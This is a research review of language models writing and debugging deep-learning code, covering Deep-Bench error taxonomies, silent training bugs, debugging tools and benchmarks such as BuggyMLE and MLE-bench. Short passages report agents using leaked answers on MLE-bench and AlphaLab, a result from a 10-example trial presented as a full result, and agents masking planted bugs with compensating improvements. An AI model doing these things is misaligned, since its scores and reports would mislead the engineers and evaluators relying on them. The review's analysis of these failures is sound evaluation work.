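Across these seven models, the rank correlation between DS-1000 and Deep-Bench is only 0.50, using the first run. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would correlate at least that strongly about a quarter of the time. Averaging five runs raises the correlation to about 0.65, since some of the disagreement in the first run was due to chance. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from Qwen Coder, which beat GPT-4o on DS-1000 but came last on Deep-Bench, even though it was built specifically for code. The top three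 models on DS-1000 scored within a point of each other, but on Deep-Bench one of them, o3-mini, led the other two by about five points.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also swapped places on DS-1000 between the two studies. GPT-4o's score fell from 60% to 51%, while Claude's rose from 54% to 62%. A change of prompt or model version could explain this, but the perfect agreement in the first study depended on a DS-1000 result that the second study didn't reproduce.

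Lowering a model's DS-1000 score by a fixed percentage does not predict its Deep-Bench score either. In the thesis, Deep-Bench scores range from 41% of the DS-1000 score for Qwen Coder to 67% for Llama 3.1 70B.

### Why the scores are lower

Deep-Bench and DS-1000 cover different work, but this explains little of why models score lower on Deep-Bench. Daghighfarsoodeh trained a classifier to recognise which stage of a project a prompt belongs to, and it assigned 93% of DS-1000 to preparing data and processing output. Only 40% of Deep-Bench belongs to that stage, on which models did best. If Deep-Bench had DS-1000's mix of stages, the seven models' average score would rise from 29.5% to about 32.5%, still far below their DS-1000 average of 53.3%.

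Solution length is a more likely explanation for the lower scores. The reference solutions average 14.8 lines on Deep-Bench and 3.6 on DS-1000. If every line had the same chance of being right and errors were independent, a 53% success rate over 3.6 lines would imply about 8% over 14.8 lines. Models did much better than that on Deep-Bench, so their lower scores don't show that deep-learning code is harder per line. But scores on snippets greatly overstate success on whole functions, and the factory's project would need many functions that work together.

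### Differences between stages and tasks

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues labelled each function by its stage in a deep-learning project:

| Stage | Functions | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing data and processing output | 210 | 33% | 31% | 22% | 14% |
| Building the model | 119 | 26% | 22% | 14% | 11% |
| Training | 75 | 31% | 28% | 21% | 16% |
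| Running the trained model | 59 | 30% | 30% | 29% | 26% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 32% | 29% | 24% | 19% |

GPT-4o led or tied in every stage. All four models did worst at building the model, which the researchers attribute to longer code that varies more from project to project. The thesis found the same weakness in its seven models, which averaged 23% on building models and 33% on preparing data and processing output. The four original models had similar scores on the functions for running a trained model. Mistral 7B had half of GPT-4o's overall score but was only four points behind on these functions, a difference of about two functions.

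The scores in the "training" row are weak evidence of how well language models handle training runs. The row's 75 functions do things like computing a loss or updating a network's weights, which a unit test can check in seconds. At the factory, such functions could all pass their tests while the network still learned badly because of a poor learning rate or mislabelled photographs.

The order of models changes when the functions are grouped by task type. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by 32% to 30% on classification, 30% to 28% on detecting objects in images, and 21% to 19% on image segmentation (assigning every pixel to a category). These leads are weak evidence that Claude is the better choice for work with photographs. The first version of Deep-Bench has only 60 classification functions, so a two-point lead there amounts to about one function, and the other two groups are smaller still.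 In the thesis, GPT-4o led on object detection by 29% to 22%, while Claude kept its lead on the other two.

Task difficulty is more consistent. Object detection and segmentation had the lowest averages across the seven models in the thesis, at about 20% and 21%, and the models scored lower on functions that work on images than on functions that work on text. Recommendation had the highest average, 46%, but includes only 17 functions.

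### Newer models and repeated attempts

Daghighfarsoodeh also tested three reasoning models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini both scored 35.4% and DeepSeek R1 scored 34.1%, about the same as the older o3-mini and only four or five points above GPT-4o. In another experiment, adding three worked examples from the same stage to each prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 31.2% to 35.2%, about as much as replacing it with a newer model would have.

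Extra attempts also helped only a little. When Daghighfarsoodeh allowed five attempts per function, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 31.2% to 37.9%. If each attempt had the same 31% chance of success on every function, the model would solve about 84% of the functions within five attempts. It must therefore be failing many of the same functions repeatedly.

Those functions may be too hard for the models, or their tests may require something that isn't in the prompts. Missing requirements would cap the scores, as they did on SWE-bench Verified.

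On functions from after September 2024, o3-mini's score fell from 36.3% to 30.0% and GPT-4o's from 31.3% to 25.4%, while Qwen Coder's rose slightly, from 23.4% to 24.1%. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 13 points to 7. The drops may have occurred because the models had seen the older code in training, but the newer functions could also be harder or use library versions that weren't in the models' training data.

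### A taxonomy of failures

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues classified the failures by adapting a taxonomy of bugs in ordinary code from *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024). Tambon and colleagues had built it from CoderEval, a benchmark of functions from open-source projects. They used its ten attempts at each of 230 Python functions by CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex, three early code models. They excluded functions that depend on other code in the same project, because the prompts often don't describe that code, and randomly sampled 333 of the remaining 1,997 failures. Two researchers labelled each failure independently, creating categories as they went, and a third settled disagreements. Some failures got more than one label.

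Three researchers sorted all of GPT-4o's failures on Deep-Bench into the same categories and added new categories where they thought it necessary. The table gives each category's share of the labels.

| Type of error | What goes wrong | CodeGen, ordinary code | Codex, ordinary code | GPT-4o, deep-learning code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | The code doesn't do what the prompt asks | 23% | 15% | 29% |
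| Missing corner case | The code fails on unusual inputs | 6% | 24% | 8% |
| Wrong input type | A function receives the wrong kind of data | 7% | 3% | 15% |
| Wrong attribute | The code uses a property or method that the object lacks | 8% | 9% | 11% |
| Hallucinated object | The code uses something that doesn't exist | 5% | 10% | 8% |
| Non-prompted consideration | The code adds a step nobody asked for | 7% | 12% | 3% |
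| Silly mistake | For example, both branches of a condition are identical | 15% | 8% | 2% |
| Incomplete generation | The code stops partway | 14% | 10% | not listed |
| Syntax error | The code breaks the rules of the language | 9% | 3% | 0% |
| Prompt-biased code | The code works only for the example in the prompt | 8% | 7% | 1% |
| Arithmetic or logic error | A calculation or condition is wrong | no such category | no such category | 17% |
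| Other added types | See below | no such category | no such category | 7% |

The other added types are slow or wasteful code, missing information in the prompt, wrong constants, and references to undefined variables or methods. The roughly 360 failures have 421 labels in total. Based on the researchers' subcategories, 57% of the labels are for mistakes specific to deep learning.

Errors with the shape of tensors are the most distinctive group. A tensor is a grid of numbers, and its shape is its size in each direction. A batch of 32 colour photographs, each 224 pixels square, could be a tensor of shape (32, 3, 224, 224). Each layer of a network is built for input of a certain shape, and the wrong shape usually stops the program. These errors are spread over several categories of the taxonomy and together account for 91 labels, or 22%.

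Some shape errors don't stop the program, because PyTorch automatically expands certain tensors to match each other. If an engineer stores 64 predictions as a column and 64 correct values as a row, subtracting one from the other gives a 64-by-64 table instead of 64 differences. Squaring and averaging the table gives a number that looks like a loss, so training continues, but the network learns to match every prediction to every correct value.

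The error types can be roughly divided by whether they normally stop a program. Those that do are nonexistent objects, undefined names, wrong attributes, wrong input types, and the shape errors elsewhere in the table. They make up 241 of the 421 labels, or 57%. The other 43% include wrong calculations, missed corner cases and functions that do the wrong job, and many of these could go unnoticed when the code runs at the factory.

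### Three failures in detail

Three printed examples show how the labels work, and two of them raise doubts about the prompts. In the simplest, a function to decode JPEG images, GPT-4o called `torch.idct`, which PyTorch doesn't have, and the program stopped with an error message about the missing function. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues suggest telling the model to use the SciPy library, which has such a function.

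Another task is to write a function, `shift_rgb`, that changes the red, green and blue levels in a batch of N images, given N values for each colour. The researchers classify GPT-4o's attempt as a shape mismatch because it applied the values directly instead of reshaping them to fit the images. But according to the printed error message, the number of shift values must equal the number of images. That message apparently comes from a check GPT-4o wrote, which suggests that the test supplied a different number of values than the prompt's N per colour. The original function also limits the results to between 0 and 1, which isn't in the printed prompt, so a model could follow the prompt and still fail.

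GPT-4o failed a test of a function that calculates a matrix for rotating an image. The researchers say it applied the scaling factors incorrectly. The test expected one entry to be 0.7071, and the result was off by 1.4, which is the error a reversed sign would produce (0.7071 − (−0.7071) ≈ 1.41). GPT-4o's code has a minus sign in that entry, as mathematics textbooks usually do, but image-processing software often counts rotation in the opposite direction. The printed prompt doesn't specify a direction.

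If that is the cause, the prompt is partly responsible for the failure, but the failure is also a good example of a silent fault. Without the test, the function would have run normally and rotated every image in the wrong direction. If the factory's engineers used it to add rotated photographs to the training set, while other code correctly rotated the marked positions of the solder joints, the marks would no longer match the joints, but training would continue.

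Only 10 of the 421 labels are for missing information in the prompt. These three examples suggest that the true number is higher, but they were chosen for illustration and can't show by how much. The examples are also consistent with the small gains from newer models and repeated attempts.

### Does deep-learning code fail differently?

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues report that models misinterpret prompts more often when they write deep-learning code, and that arithmetic and logic errors, poor performance and missing prompt information are new problems specific to it. Their comparison can't support these conclusions, because they compare GPT-4o's failures on Deep-Bench with CodeGen's failures on ordinary code, so both the model and the tasks differ.

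Changing the model can, by itself, greatly change the mix of error types. Codex and CodeGen attempted the same functions, and the same people labelled the failures, yet missing corner cases made up 24% of Codex's labels and only 6% of CodeGen's. This 18-point difference can't be attributed to deep learning, and it is larger than any difference between CodeGen and GPT-4o in the categories that both studies used.

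The new categories are also weak evidence. Tambon and colleagues may have filed wrong calculations under another heading, such as misinterpretation, though they could have created a category for arithmetic and didn't, which slightly favours a real difference. But such errors are not confined to deep learning. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025; later extended to studies from June 2026) found logic errors and slow code throughout the literature on general programming. Slow code received only three labels on Deep-Bench, so it can hardly be a characteristic problem there.

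A fair comparison would require one model to write both ordinary and deep-learning functions from equally detailed prompts, and the same people to label the failures without knowing what result to expect. Until then, the safest claim is only that deep-learning code gives a model additional ways to fail, mainly through tensor shapes and the details of large libraries. People also often misuse those libraries when they write deep-learning code.

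The breakdown also covers only failures that the tests caught, which is a more important gap for the factory. It leaves out any mistakes in the roughly 160 functions on which GPT-4o passed. A handful of tests can easily miss a fault that appears only with a different batch size, on different hardware, or after thousands of training steps.

### Other ways to count errors

Error taxonomies are hard to compare because they count different things. Ma, Wang and colleagues report that shape mismatches caused 77% of failures when models wrote complete neural networks, compared with 22% of the labels on Deep-Bench. The 77% figure comes from their earlier analysis of 3,677 failures by eight models, cited in *DeepGroundRepair* (2026). It covers only programs that crashed while running, not those that ran and gave a wrong answer. A complete network also has many more connections between layers where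 shapes can mismatch than a single function does.

The word "hallucination" causes similar confusion. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 3,120 code samples from two benchmarks and used the word only for code that plainly contradicted known facts. They sorted hallucinations into conflicts with the user's requirements, the surrounding code, or real-world knowledge, and divided these into 12 types. Conflicts with the requirements were the most common for every model and on both benchmarks.

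Liu and colleagues' main example is a task to generate a number sequence whose early terms include a 3. One program sets that term to 1, which counts as a hallucination because it directly contradicts the task. Another starts correctly but tries to use a later term before calculating it. It also fails, but they classify the mistake as faulty reasoning. A useless line of code can also be a hallucination, even if it does no harm. By this definition, the call to `torch.idct` is a hallucination, but most wrong calculations aren't. A model that rarely hallucinates can therefore still produce many silent faults.

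The survey by Gao and colleagues is broader, covering 126 studies. The studies most often reported functional bugs, where code does the wrong thing, and stability bugs, which include crashes, slow code and code that is hard to maintain. These totals count the studies that found each type of bug, not how often models produce it. Half of the studies used existing datasets such as HumanEval, so the survey describes short tasks much better than machine-learning systems.

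### Which errors shrank

The clearest decline is in basic mistakes. On the same functions, syntax errors fell from 9% of labels with CodeGen to 3% with Codex, silly mistakes from 15% to 8%, and incomplete code from 14% to 10%. On Deep-Bench, GPT-4o made no syntax errors, and silly mistakes were down to 2%. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues also credit this decline to the stronger model. The change of tasks is less of a problem here, since there is no obvious reason why correct syntax would be easier to write in deep-learning functions.

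Invented functions and wrong attributes persisted, together making up 13% of CodeGen's labels and 19% of both Codex's and GPT-4o's. Small models that anyone can download still make these errors. In examples that Ma and colleagues published in October 2026, Gemma-12B called a nonexistent PyTorch layer, `nn.Concatenate`, and passed an unsupported parameter to a layer in PaddlePaddle, a Chinese deep-learning library. These results are weak evidence about today's leading models, which are far more capable.

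Shares can mislead about progress because they always add up to 100%. Suppose an old model fails on 100 functions, 40 times because of syntax errors and 20 times because of missed corner cases. A new model fails on 50, with no syntax errors and 15 missed corner cases. The share of corner cases has risen from 20% to 30%, although the new model misses fewer of them. The higher shares for Codex and GPT-4o in some rows of the table mean that those errors make up more of the remaining debugging work, which can happen without the errors becoming more frequent.

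Tambon and colleagues asked 34 programmers and researchers about each type of error in their taxonomy. Respondents considered syntax errors and silly mistakes easy to fix. They found missing corner cases the hardest to diagnose and misinterpretations the hardest to fix, with the latter often requiring a new prompt or extensive manual work. One respondent warned that programmers can become complacent because the code looks reasonable.

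Tambon and colleagues also used the survey to compare how often respondents encountered each type of error with how often it occurred in the benchmark sample. The rank correlation was 0.47 for Codex, 0.28 for PanGu-Coder and −0.18 for CodeGen. Nearly all the respondents used ChatGPT, which is closest to Codex, so a benchmark's error mix seems to match users' experience better when it comes from a similar model. With only ten types of error, though, even the 0.47 correlation could be due to chance. Respondents also encountered fewer misinterpretations than the benchmark would suggest, perhaps because they wrote fuller prompts than CoderEval's short descriptions.

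It also matters to engineers which errors software can catch. Ma and colleagues built a tool that checks whether the functions a model is likely to need exist, then gives the model their documentation. If the program then stops because of a shape mismatch, the tool traces the shapes through the network and prompts the model to correct the layer responsible. In one of their examples, a layer is set to take 25,088 numbers (512 × 7 × 7) but receives 401,408 (512 × 28 × 28), probably because the earlier layers shrank the image less than the programmed size required. The error message points to the line where the data reached the layer, but the wrong number is in an earlier line that created the layer.

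In tests on 100 tasks with six open-weight models, the tool raised the share of programs that ran by an average of 85% over four simpler methods. This is a relative gain, so 40% would become 74%, for example. The tool also improved how well programs matched the request by 18%, but this was measured only against the two methods that already used error messages to repair code. The repair step runs only after a program crashes, so it would never examine GPT-4o's rotation function, which runs and returns a matrix of the right shape.

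## Faults in real training systems and tests of debugging

An error breakdown helps engineers only if the errors in it resemble the faults in their own projects. Two studies from 2019 catalogued such faults in deep-learning code. Language models wrote very little code then, so the studies describe people's mistakes.

### What goes wrong in people's code

In *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics* (2019), Islam, Nguyen and colleagues examined 2,716 Stack Overflow posts and 500 GitHub commits involving five deep-learning libraries, and found 415 bugs in the posts and 555 in the commits. In the posts, 26% of the bugs were in the data, for example because the programmer had skipped a cleaning step. By stage, 32% arose in preparing data, 27% in training and 23% in choosing the model. About two thirds crashed the program, and most of the others caused poor accuracy or wrong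 output without an error message.

The share of crashes is close to that on Deep-Bench, where 57% of the labels for GPT-4o's errors described faults that normally stop a program. But the share depends heavily on whether researchers look at posts or commits. For the Torch library, 60% of the bugs in posts caused a crash, compared with 16% of those in commits. A statistical test found no significant difference between the two sources, so Islam and colleagues conclude that bugs have similar effects in both. However, the test compared only five libraries, so it could easily miss a gap this large.

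For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) labelled 1,059 posts, issues and code changes, of which 149 involved a fault specific to deep learning. They then interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners, who described another 226 examples. The team sorted all 375 into 92 types under five headings: the model, tensors and inputs, training, GPUs, and library calls. The table lists the five most common types from each source, and one type appears in both lists.

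| Fault | Posts and code changes (149) | Interviews (226) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tensor shape | 21 | 5 |
| Wrong input shape for a layer | 16 | 2 |
| Wrong use of a library function | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong input shape for a function | 6 | 0 |
| Missing preprocessing | 11 | 22 |
| Wrong preprocessing | 2 | 15 |
| Poorly chosen network structure | 1 | 15 |
| Too little training data | 0 | 14 |
| Wrong labels in the training data | 1 | 12 |

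The three kinds of shape error make up 29% of the faults in posts and code changes, but only 3% of those in the interviews. They make up 22% of the labels on Deep-Bench, so the benchmark is much closer to the posts and code changes than to what engineers recalled in interviews. Deep-Bench has no faults like mislabelled or insufficient training data, because each prompt specifies what a function receives and returns.

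The public record of faults is skewed because some problems are easier to post about than others. A programmer can paste an error message into a forum, but Humbatova and colleagues point out that asking online rarely solves a training problem. The interviewees who had answered the most questions on Stack Overflow agreed that the questions there don't fully represent real projects.

The skew matters because the faults missing from the public record take a lot of effort to fix. In a follow-up survey of 21 other developers, 95% had met problems with training data, and 78% of those who rated the effort needed to fix them called it high. Although 67% had also met wrong tensor shapes, nobody rated the effort to fix them as high. An error breakdown from a benchmark like Deep-Bench therefore best covers faults that take less effort to fix.

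Misinterpreting the prompt accounted for 29% of GPT-4o's error labels on Deep-Bench. This error doesn't appear in either study, and people who write code for themselves usually know what they want it to do. A team that hands its training code to a model should expect this error in addition to the usual human ones.

Models make the usual human errors when they run whole experiments. In *AlphaLab* (2026), where agents carry out research by themselves, crashes were the most common failure in model-written code. On an electricity dataset, 55% of GPT-5.2's experiments failed, mainly because a new version of PyTorch had changed functions that several other libraries depend on. In the commits they studied, Islam and colleagues attribute 58% of TensorFlow bugs and 51% of Keras bugs to the same kind of change. Some of GPT-5.2's completed experiments had faults that raised no error. Several error rates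 were suspiciously low, probably because of leaked data, and some results on a traffic dataset came from a quick trial on 10 examples instead of the full 6,034.

### A loss that looks too good

Suppose the factory also trains a language model on old inspection reports so that it can write new ones. The training code splits each report into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model learns to predict the next token. Reports differ in length, but a batch has to be a rectangular grid, so the code fills out the shorter ones with meaningless padding tokens.

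The loss at each position measures how badly the model predicted that token. The average should leave out the padding:

L = Σ mᵢℓᵢ / Σ mᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the loss at position i, and mᵢ is 1 for a real token and 0 for padding. Programmers call the list of m values the loss mask. If the engineer forgets the mask, the code averages over all N positions instead:

L_faulty = Σ ℓᵢ / N

In a batch of four reports with 100, 20, 20 and 20 tokens, padding brings each to 100, so only 160 of the 400 positions hold real tokens. The model soon learns that padding follows padding, and its loss there drops to almost zero. If its average loss on real tokens is 2.0, the correct code gives 2.0, while the faulty code averages over all 400 positions and gives about 160 × 2.0 / 400 = 0.8.

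The program runs normally, and its loss curve falls faster than it should. But the training signal from real tokens is only 40% of its proper size in this batch, and the reported loss depends on the amount of padding. Suppose the engineer tests a second model, whose true loss is 2.2, in larger batches where only a quarter of the positions are real. The faulty code reports a loss of 0.55, so the engineer picks the second model even though it is worse.

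A unit test could easily miss this fault. Programmers tend to test with two or three short examples of equal length, and without padding the two formulas give the same answer. Tests that the loss is finite, or that it falls after a few steps, would also pass. Computing the loss twice on the same batch, the second time with 100 extra columns of padding, would reveal the fault. The correct loss stays at 2.0, while the faulty one drops from 0.8 to 0.4. This check takes seconds and needs no training run, but somebody has to realise that padding shouldn't affect the loss. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) describes a universal test for silent bugs as infeasible, because the correct result depends on the function, its input and the context.

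Similar faults occur in professional software. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a loss mask for GLM-5.3-Flash that left out the token marking the end of a reply. The model still learned from the rest of each conversation, so the loss fell as usual, but it got no training in when to stop.

### Catching silent errors during training

In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 88 silent training errors with known causes. The users' own code caused 32% of them and the training frameworks another 32%. The rest came mostly from mathematical routines, hardware and compilers, so an engineer can write correct code and still get a badly trained model. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) had already documented 77 reproducible silent bugs in TensorFlow and its companion library Keras.

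The best-known case is a bug in the training of BLOOM-176B, a large language model that the company Hugging Face trained in 2022 on 384 chips for three and a half months. The software divided most of the network between chips but gave several chips identical copies of certain small layers. The bug limited the size of updates on only the first chip, so the copies slowly became different. The loss and accuracy looked normal, and the developers noticed the problem only after 10 days, while investigating another error. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the copies after 4,000 steps raised the test loss by 4.7%.

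The tool TrainCheck looks for broken rules instead of strange loss curves. It first records correct example programs, such as a library's official tutorials, and finds relations that always hold in them. For example, copies of the same layer on different chips must have equal weights. It also works out when each rule applies, since most layers in BLOOM were supposed to differ between chips. During a new training run, it checks the rules at each step. In the reproduction of the BLOOM bug, it raised an alarm on the third step, one step after the faulty code first ran.

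Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real-world errors they had reproduced. It detected 18, all within one training step of the fault taking effect. Its reports identified the exact cause of 10 and came close to the cause of the other 8. Methods that monitor loss, accuracy and similar metrics detected only two of the 20 errors, both in models that had stopped learning altogether. A method that checks tensor shapes detected one. TrainCheck also helped to find six previously unknown bugs. The researchers report low false-alarm rates on 63 training programs without known bugs.

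The comparison with loss curves matters most to anyone who lets an agent supervise training, because an agent that watches only the loss would probably have missed most of these errors too, however well it writes code. *TTrace* (2025) gives another example, in which a faulty program's loss stays close to the correct program's for many steps.

TrainCheck missed a bug that ended training too early and another that corrupted a saved checkpoint, because neither affected the steps it monitored. By design, it also doesn't cover poor choices of settings, such as the learning rate. It would presumably miss the factory's mislabelled photographs too, since training on a wrong label breaks none of its rules.

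Plumbline, which Amazon uses in production, compares each part of a training system with a trusted reference before a long run starts. In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues applied it to five recent language models and three training frameworks and found 61 naturally occurring problems, 32 of them silent. Comparisons with a reference, such as the model's official release, were the first to detect 29 of the 32 silent problems. Short training runs, which Plumbline checks for stability and for whether they follow the recipe, were the first to detect 21 problems, only one of them silent.

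A falling loss is weak evidence that training is working correctly. In one of the silent problems, the software loading OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b swapped the rows and columns of one weight matrix in each of 32 parts of the network. The matrices were square, so their shapes stayed correct. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell and the run passed the stability check. In another case, the number format was too coarse for very small updates, so 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed stayed the same.

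### Planted faults are easier

Researchers who want to test a debugging method can collect natural faults or plant faults in working code. Planting is much easier, since the researcher already knows the right answer and can produce as many faults as needed. But a method can perform far better on planted faults than on natural ones.

In *torchtest2*, Gwardys (2026) describes a tool that runs 18 quick checks on a network and a single batch of data, such as checking that every weight changes after a training step. On 191 networks from families new to the tool, it detected 78% of the planted silent bugs, compared with 48% for a tool that monitored training. But only 3 of 28 natural silent bugs from Stack Overflow, and 3 of 18 from TrainCheck's published collection, were of a kind that such a tool could detect.

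The planted bugs were all in places the tool examines, but many of the natural ones were in parts it doesn't examine, such as the software that coordinates several chips. The 78% was therefore a poor guide to how many natural bugs the tool could find. The tool is still useful, since it found a natural bug in GCViT, an image-recognition network, that made the prediction for one image depend on the other images in the batch.

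Collections of reportedly real faults aren't always much better. According to Gwardys, *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) found that only a minority of the faults in five such collections met its conditions for realism. Tests of language models use both kinds of fault, so the same caution applies to their success rates.

### Language models as debuggers

An early comparison with specialist tools favoured the language model, GPT-4. In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) used 25 planted faults and a set of reproduced real ones, such as a wrong loss function or learning rate. They showed GPT-4 each faulty program and asked for a list of possible causes. Its average recall was 0.91, meaning that its lists included about nine in ten of the true faults. However, recall doesn't penalize wrong suggestions, and checking each one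 might take another training run.

The best specialist tool reached a recall of 0.31 against the original list of correct answers. Kim and colleagues then searched for other changes that fixed the programs at least as well. When they accepted those as correct too, the best recall rose to 0.61. A poorly performing network often has several good repairs, so a benchmark that accepts only one will underrate a debugger, just as narrow tests on SWE-bench Verified rejected correct solutions.

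Before repairing a bug, an engineer usually has to reproduce it, which means writing code that reliably triggers it. *RepGen* (2026) tests this step on 106 natural bugs from 16 GitHub projects. The best of 24 setups that used only a language model reproduced 60% of the bugs. RepGen raised this to 80% by giving the model relevant code from the project and checking its attempts.

*BuggyMLE* (2026) tests recent agents on machine-learning projects with planted bugs. The first column of figures below is for projects with one bug each, and the other two are for a harder setting with several bugs per project.

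| Model | One bug: projects fully repaired | Several bugs: bugs fixed | Several bugs: projects fully repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.5% | 82.7% | 31.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.9% | 77.3% | 27.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% | 47.3% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.3% | 13.6% | 0% |

A score of 95.5% on single bugs is a poor guide to performance on a project with many bugs. In the harder setting, Opus 5.5 fixed more than 80% of the bugs but left at least one unfixed in about two thirds of the projects. When each project had 50 bugs, it fixed 55% of them and fully repaired only 9% of the projects.

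Even so, Opus 5.5 improved 82% of the 50-bug projects, and nine of them ended up scoring higher than they had before the bugs were planted. The table's percentages for fully repaired projects are all multiples of 1/22, which suggests that there were 22 projects and that Opus 5.5 fully repaired two. If so, at least seven projects beat their original scores while still containing planted bugs. An agent can evidently make up for a fault by improving something else, so a manager at the factory who looked only at the final accuracy could accept a system that still has bugs.

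SilentTrain Bench comes closer to natural silent faults. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent at Meta build it from TrainCheck's collection and the histories of public training frameworks and research projects. Each of its ten tasks is to repair a silent fault in training code, and a program scores whether the patch restores performance.

After the agent had written five versions of the benchmark, the tasks were still easy enough that the model Muse Spark 1.1 scored above 92 out of 100. The researchers then split the project into two branches. The agent continued alone in one, while in the other people told it to use jobs lasting several hours, include complete files instead of excerpts, and test how the repaired code behaves.

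| Model | Score on the agent's own version | Score on the version with human guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1 | 64.2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 85.6 | 54.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 83.8 | 48.8 |

Both versions test the same skill and draw on the same sources, but scores were 24 to 35 points lower on the more realistic one. This is good evidence that short excerpts make silent faults look easier to repair than they are. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because each model attempted each of the ten tasks only once. The procedure also kept the valid version on which Muse Spark scored lowest, so some of the low scores may be due to chance.

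Familiar bugs are another reason for high scores. An AI judge that reviewed drafts of the team's benchmarks flagged two tasks as well-known pitfalls with answers on Stack Overflow. In one, the code failed to clear the previous step's gradients (the values training uses to adjust the weights). Muse Spark got full marks, and according to the judge's review, the models had probably memorized the solutions.

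### Do the best general bug fixers also lead here?

These experiments include too few models to show whether programming benchmarks predict how well a model debugs training systems. Kim and colleagues tested three GPT models, but tested only GPT-4 on finding faults. SilentTrain Bench has scores for three models. *BuggyMLE* covers the four Claude models in the table and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which repaired 4.5% of the single-bug projects. None of these studies compares its models' scores with their results on a general bug-fixing benchmark such as SWE-bench.

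The results fit the idea that stronger models are better at debugging deep-learning code. Newer Claude models did better than older ones, and the three models on SilentTrain Bench ranked in the same order in both versions. But the results are weak evidence for ranking models of similar ability, since the gap between Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 was only one project out of 22, both with one bug and with several.

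A proper test would give a dozen or more recent models the same naturally occurring silent faults, with repeated attempts at each, and compare the models' ranking with their ranking on general bug fixing. Until someone runs such a test, a high SWE-bench score is a reason to try a model on broken training code, but it doesn't show how often the model will succeed.

### Knowing that there is a fault

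Most of these tests give the model a large hint by telling it that the code has a fault. At the factory, nobody would ask an agent to look for mislabelled photographs until someone suspected there were some. A repair score can't measure how often a model would identify a possible fault without being prompted.

*RECLAIM* (2026), which asks agents to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers, includes one encouraging case. One paper's released code let users set a value called gamma, with a default of 0.9, but the training script never passed it to the network, which used 0.5 instead. Muse Spark 1.2 noticed the mismatch while reading the code, corrected it and reproduced the published result, using 2.4 of the 8 chip-hours allowed. It hadn't been asked to look for bugs, but it knew what the result should be, which the factory's engineers wouldn't.

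Amazon's system deals with this problem by giving the agent references to check against. A coding agent runs Plumbline's checks on each new model, whether or not anyone suspects a fault, and then traces the failures. Of the 61 diagnoses, 50 identified the faulty code itself. In one case, a run on eight machines had run out of memory and stopped. A small check reproduced the failure on one machine in about three minutes, and the agent traced it to an operation whose memory use grew with the square of the text's length.

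The agent chooses which checks to run but cannot change the rules for passing them, and a person approves its plan and confirms every problem. Wen and colleagues don't report how many of the 61 problems the agent would have found without the checks or the reviewer, so their results are evidence for the agent, checks and reviewer together, not for the model alone.

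## Agents that build and train models under automatic scoring

Most of the work in a deep-learning project comes before debugging. Several benchmarks test this work by giving an agent a dataset and a goal, letting it write and run training code, and automatically scoring the finished model. Their tasks are much closer to the factory's project than those in HumanEval or SWE-bench. The best agents now do well on some of these benchmarks, but their scores vary a lot with the scaffold and the time limit.

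### Medals in Kaggle competitions

Kaggle is a website where organisations post a dataset and a prediction problem, and teams compete to build the most accurate model. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI built *MLE-bench* from 75 past Kaggle competitions involving images, text, sound and tables. For each competition, the agent gets the description and the data, trains models, and submits a file of predictions. A program scores the predictions against answers the agent can't see and works out where that score would have placed on the human leaderboard. The attempt succeeds if the placing would have won a medal. A bronze medal requires finishing in the top 10% when there are 1,000 or more teams, but only the top 40% when there are fewer than 250.

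In 2024 the best agent, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, won medals in 16.9% of the competitions. *Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, running each three times with six hours and one GPU per competition. Each model used its developer's own scaffold.

| Model | 22 easier competitions | 38 medium | 15 hard | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3% | 78.1% | 46.7% | 72.4% |
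| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.3% | 69.3% | 46.7% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 77.3% | 61.4% | 37.8% | 61.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 77.3% | 45.6% | 42.2% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview | 54.5% | 24.6% | 24.4% | 33.3% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol achieved a higher rate, 78.2%, when they took turns. After at most five experiments, one model handed its files to the other, which started with an empty memory. On the hard competitions, the pair had a medal rate of 62.2%, compared with at most 46.7% for any model working alone.

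Researchers often save money by running only the 22 easier competitions, known as MLE-bench Lite. The first four models in the table score within three points of each other on Lite, but their scores on the full set span 18 points, so Lite scores are a poor way to choose between leading models.

The highest entry on the official MLE-bench leaderboard, from February 2026, has a medal rate of 77.8%, but its developers acknowledge that their agent used leaked answers. The best entry without known leakage has a rate of 61.3%. The benchmark's maintainers list problems with 11 of the 75 competitions, including four that leak answers. Those four can account for only about five points of the 16.5-point gap, so if there are no other leaks, most of the gap must have another cause. The leading entry combined four models, which may have helped.

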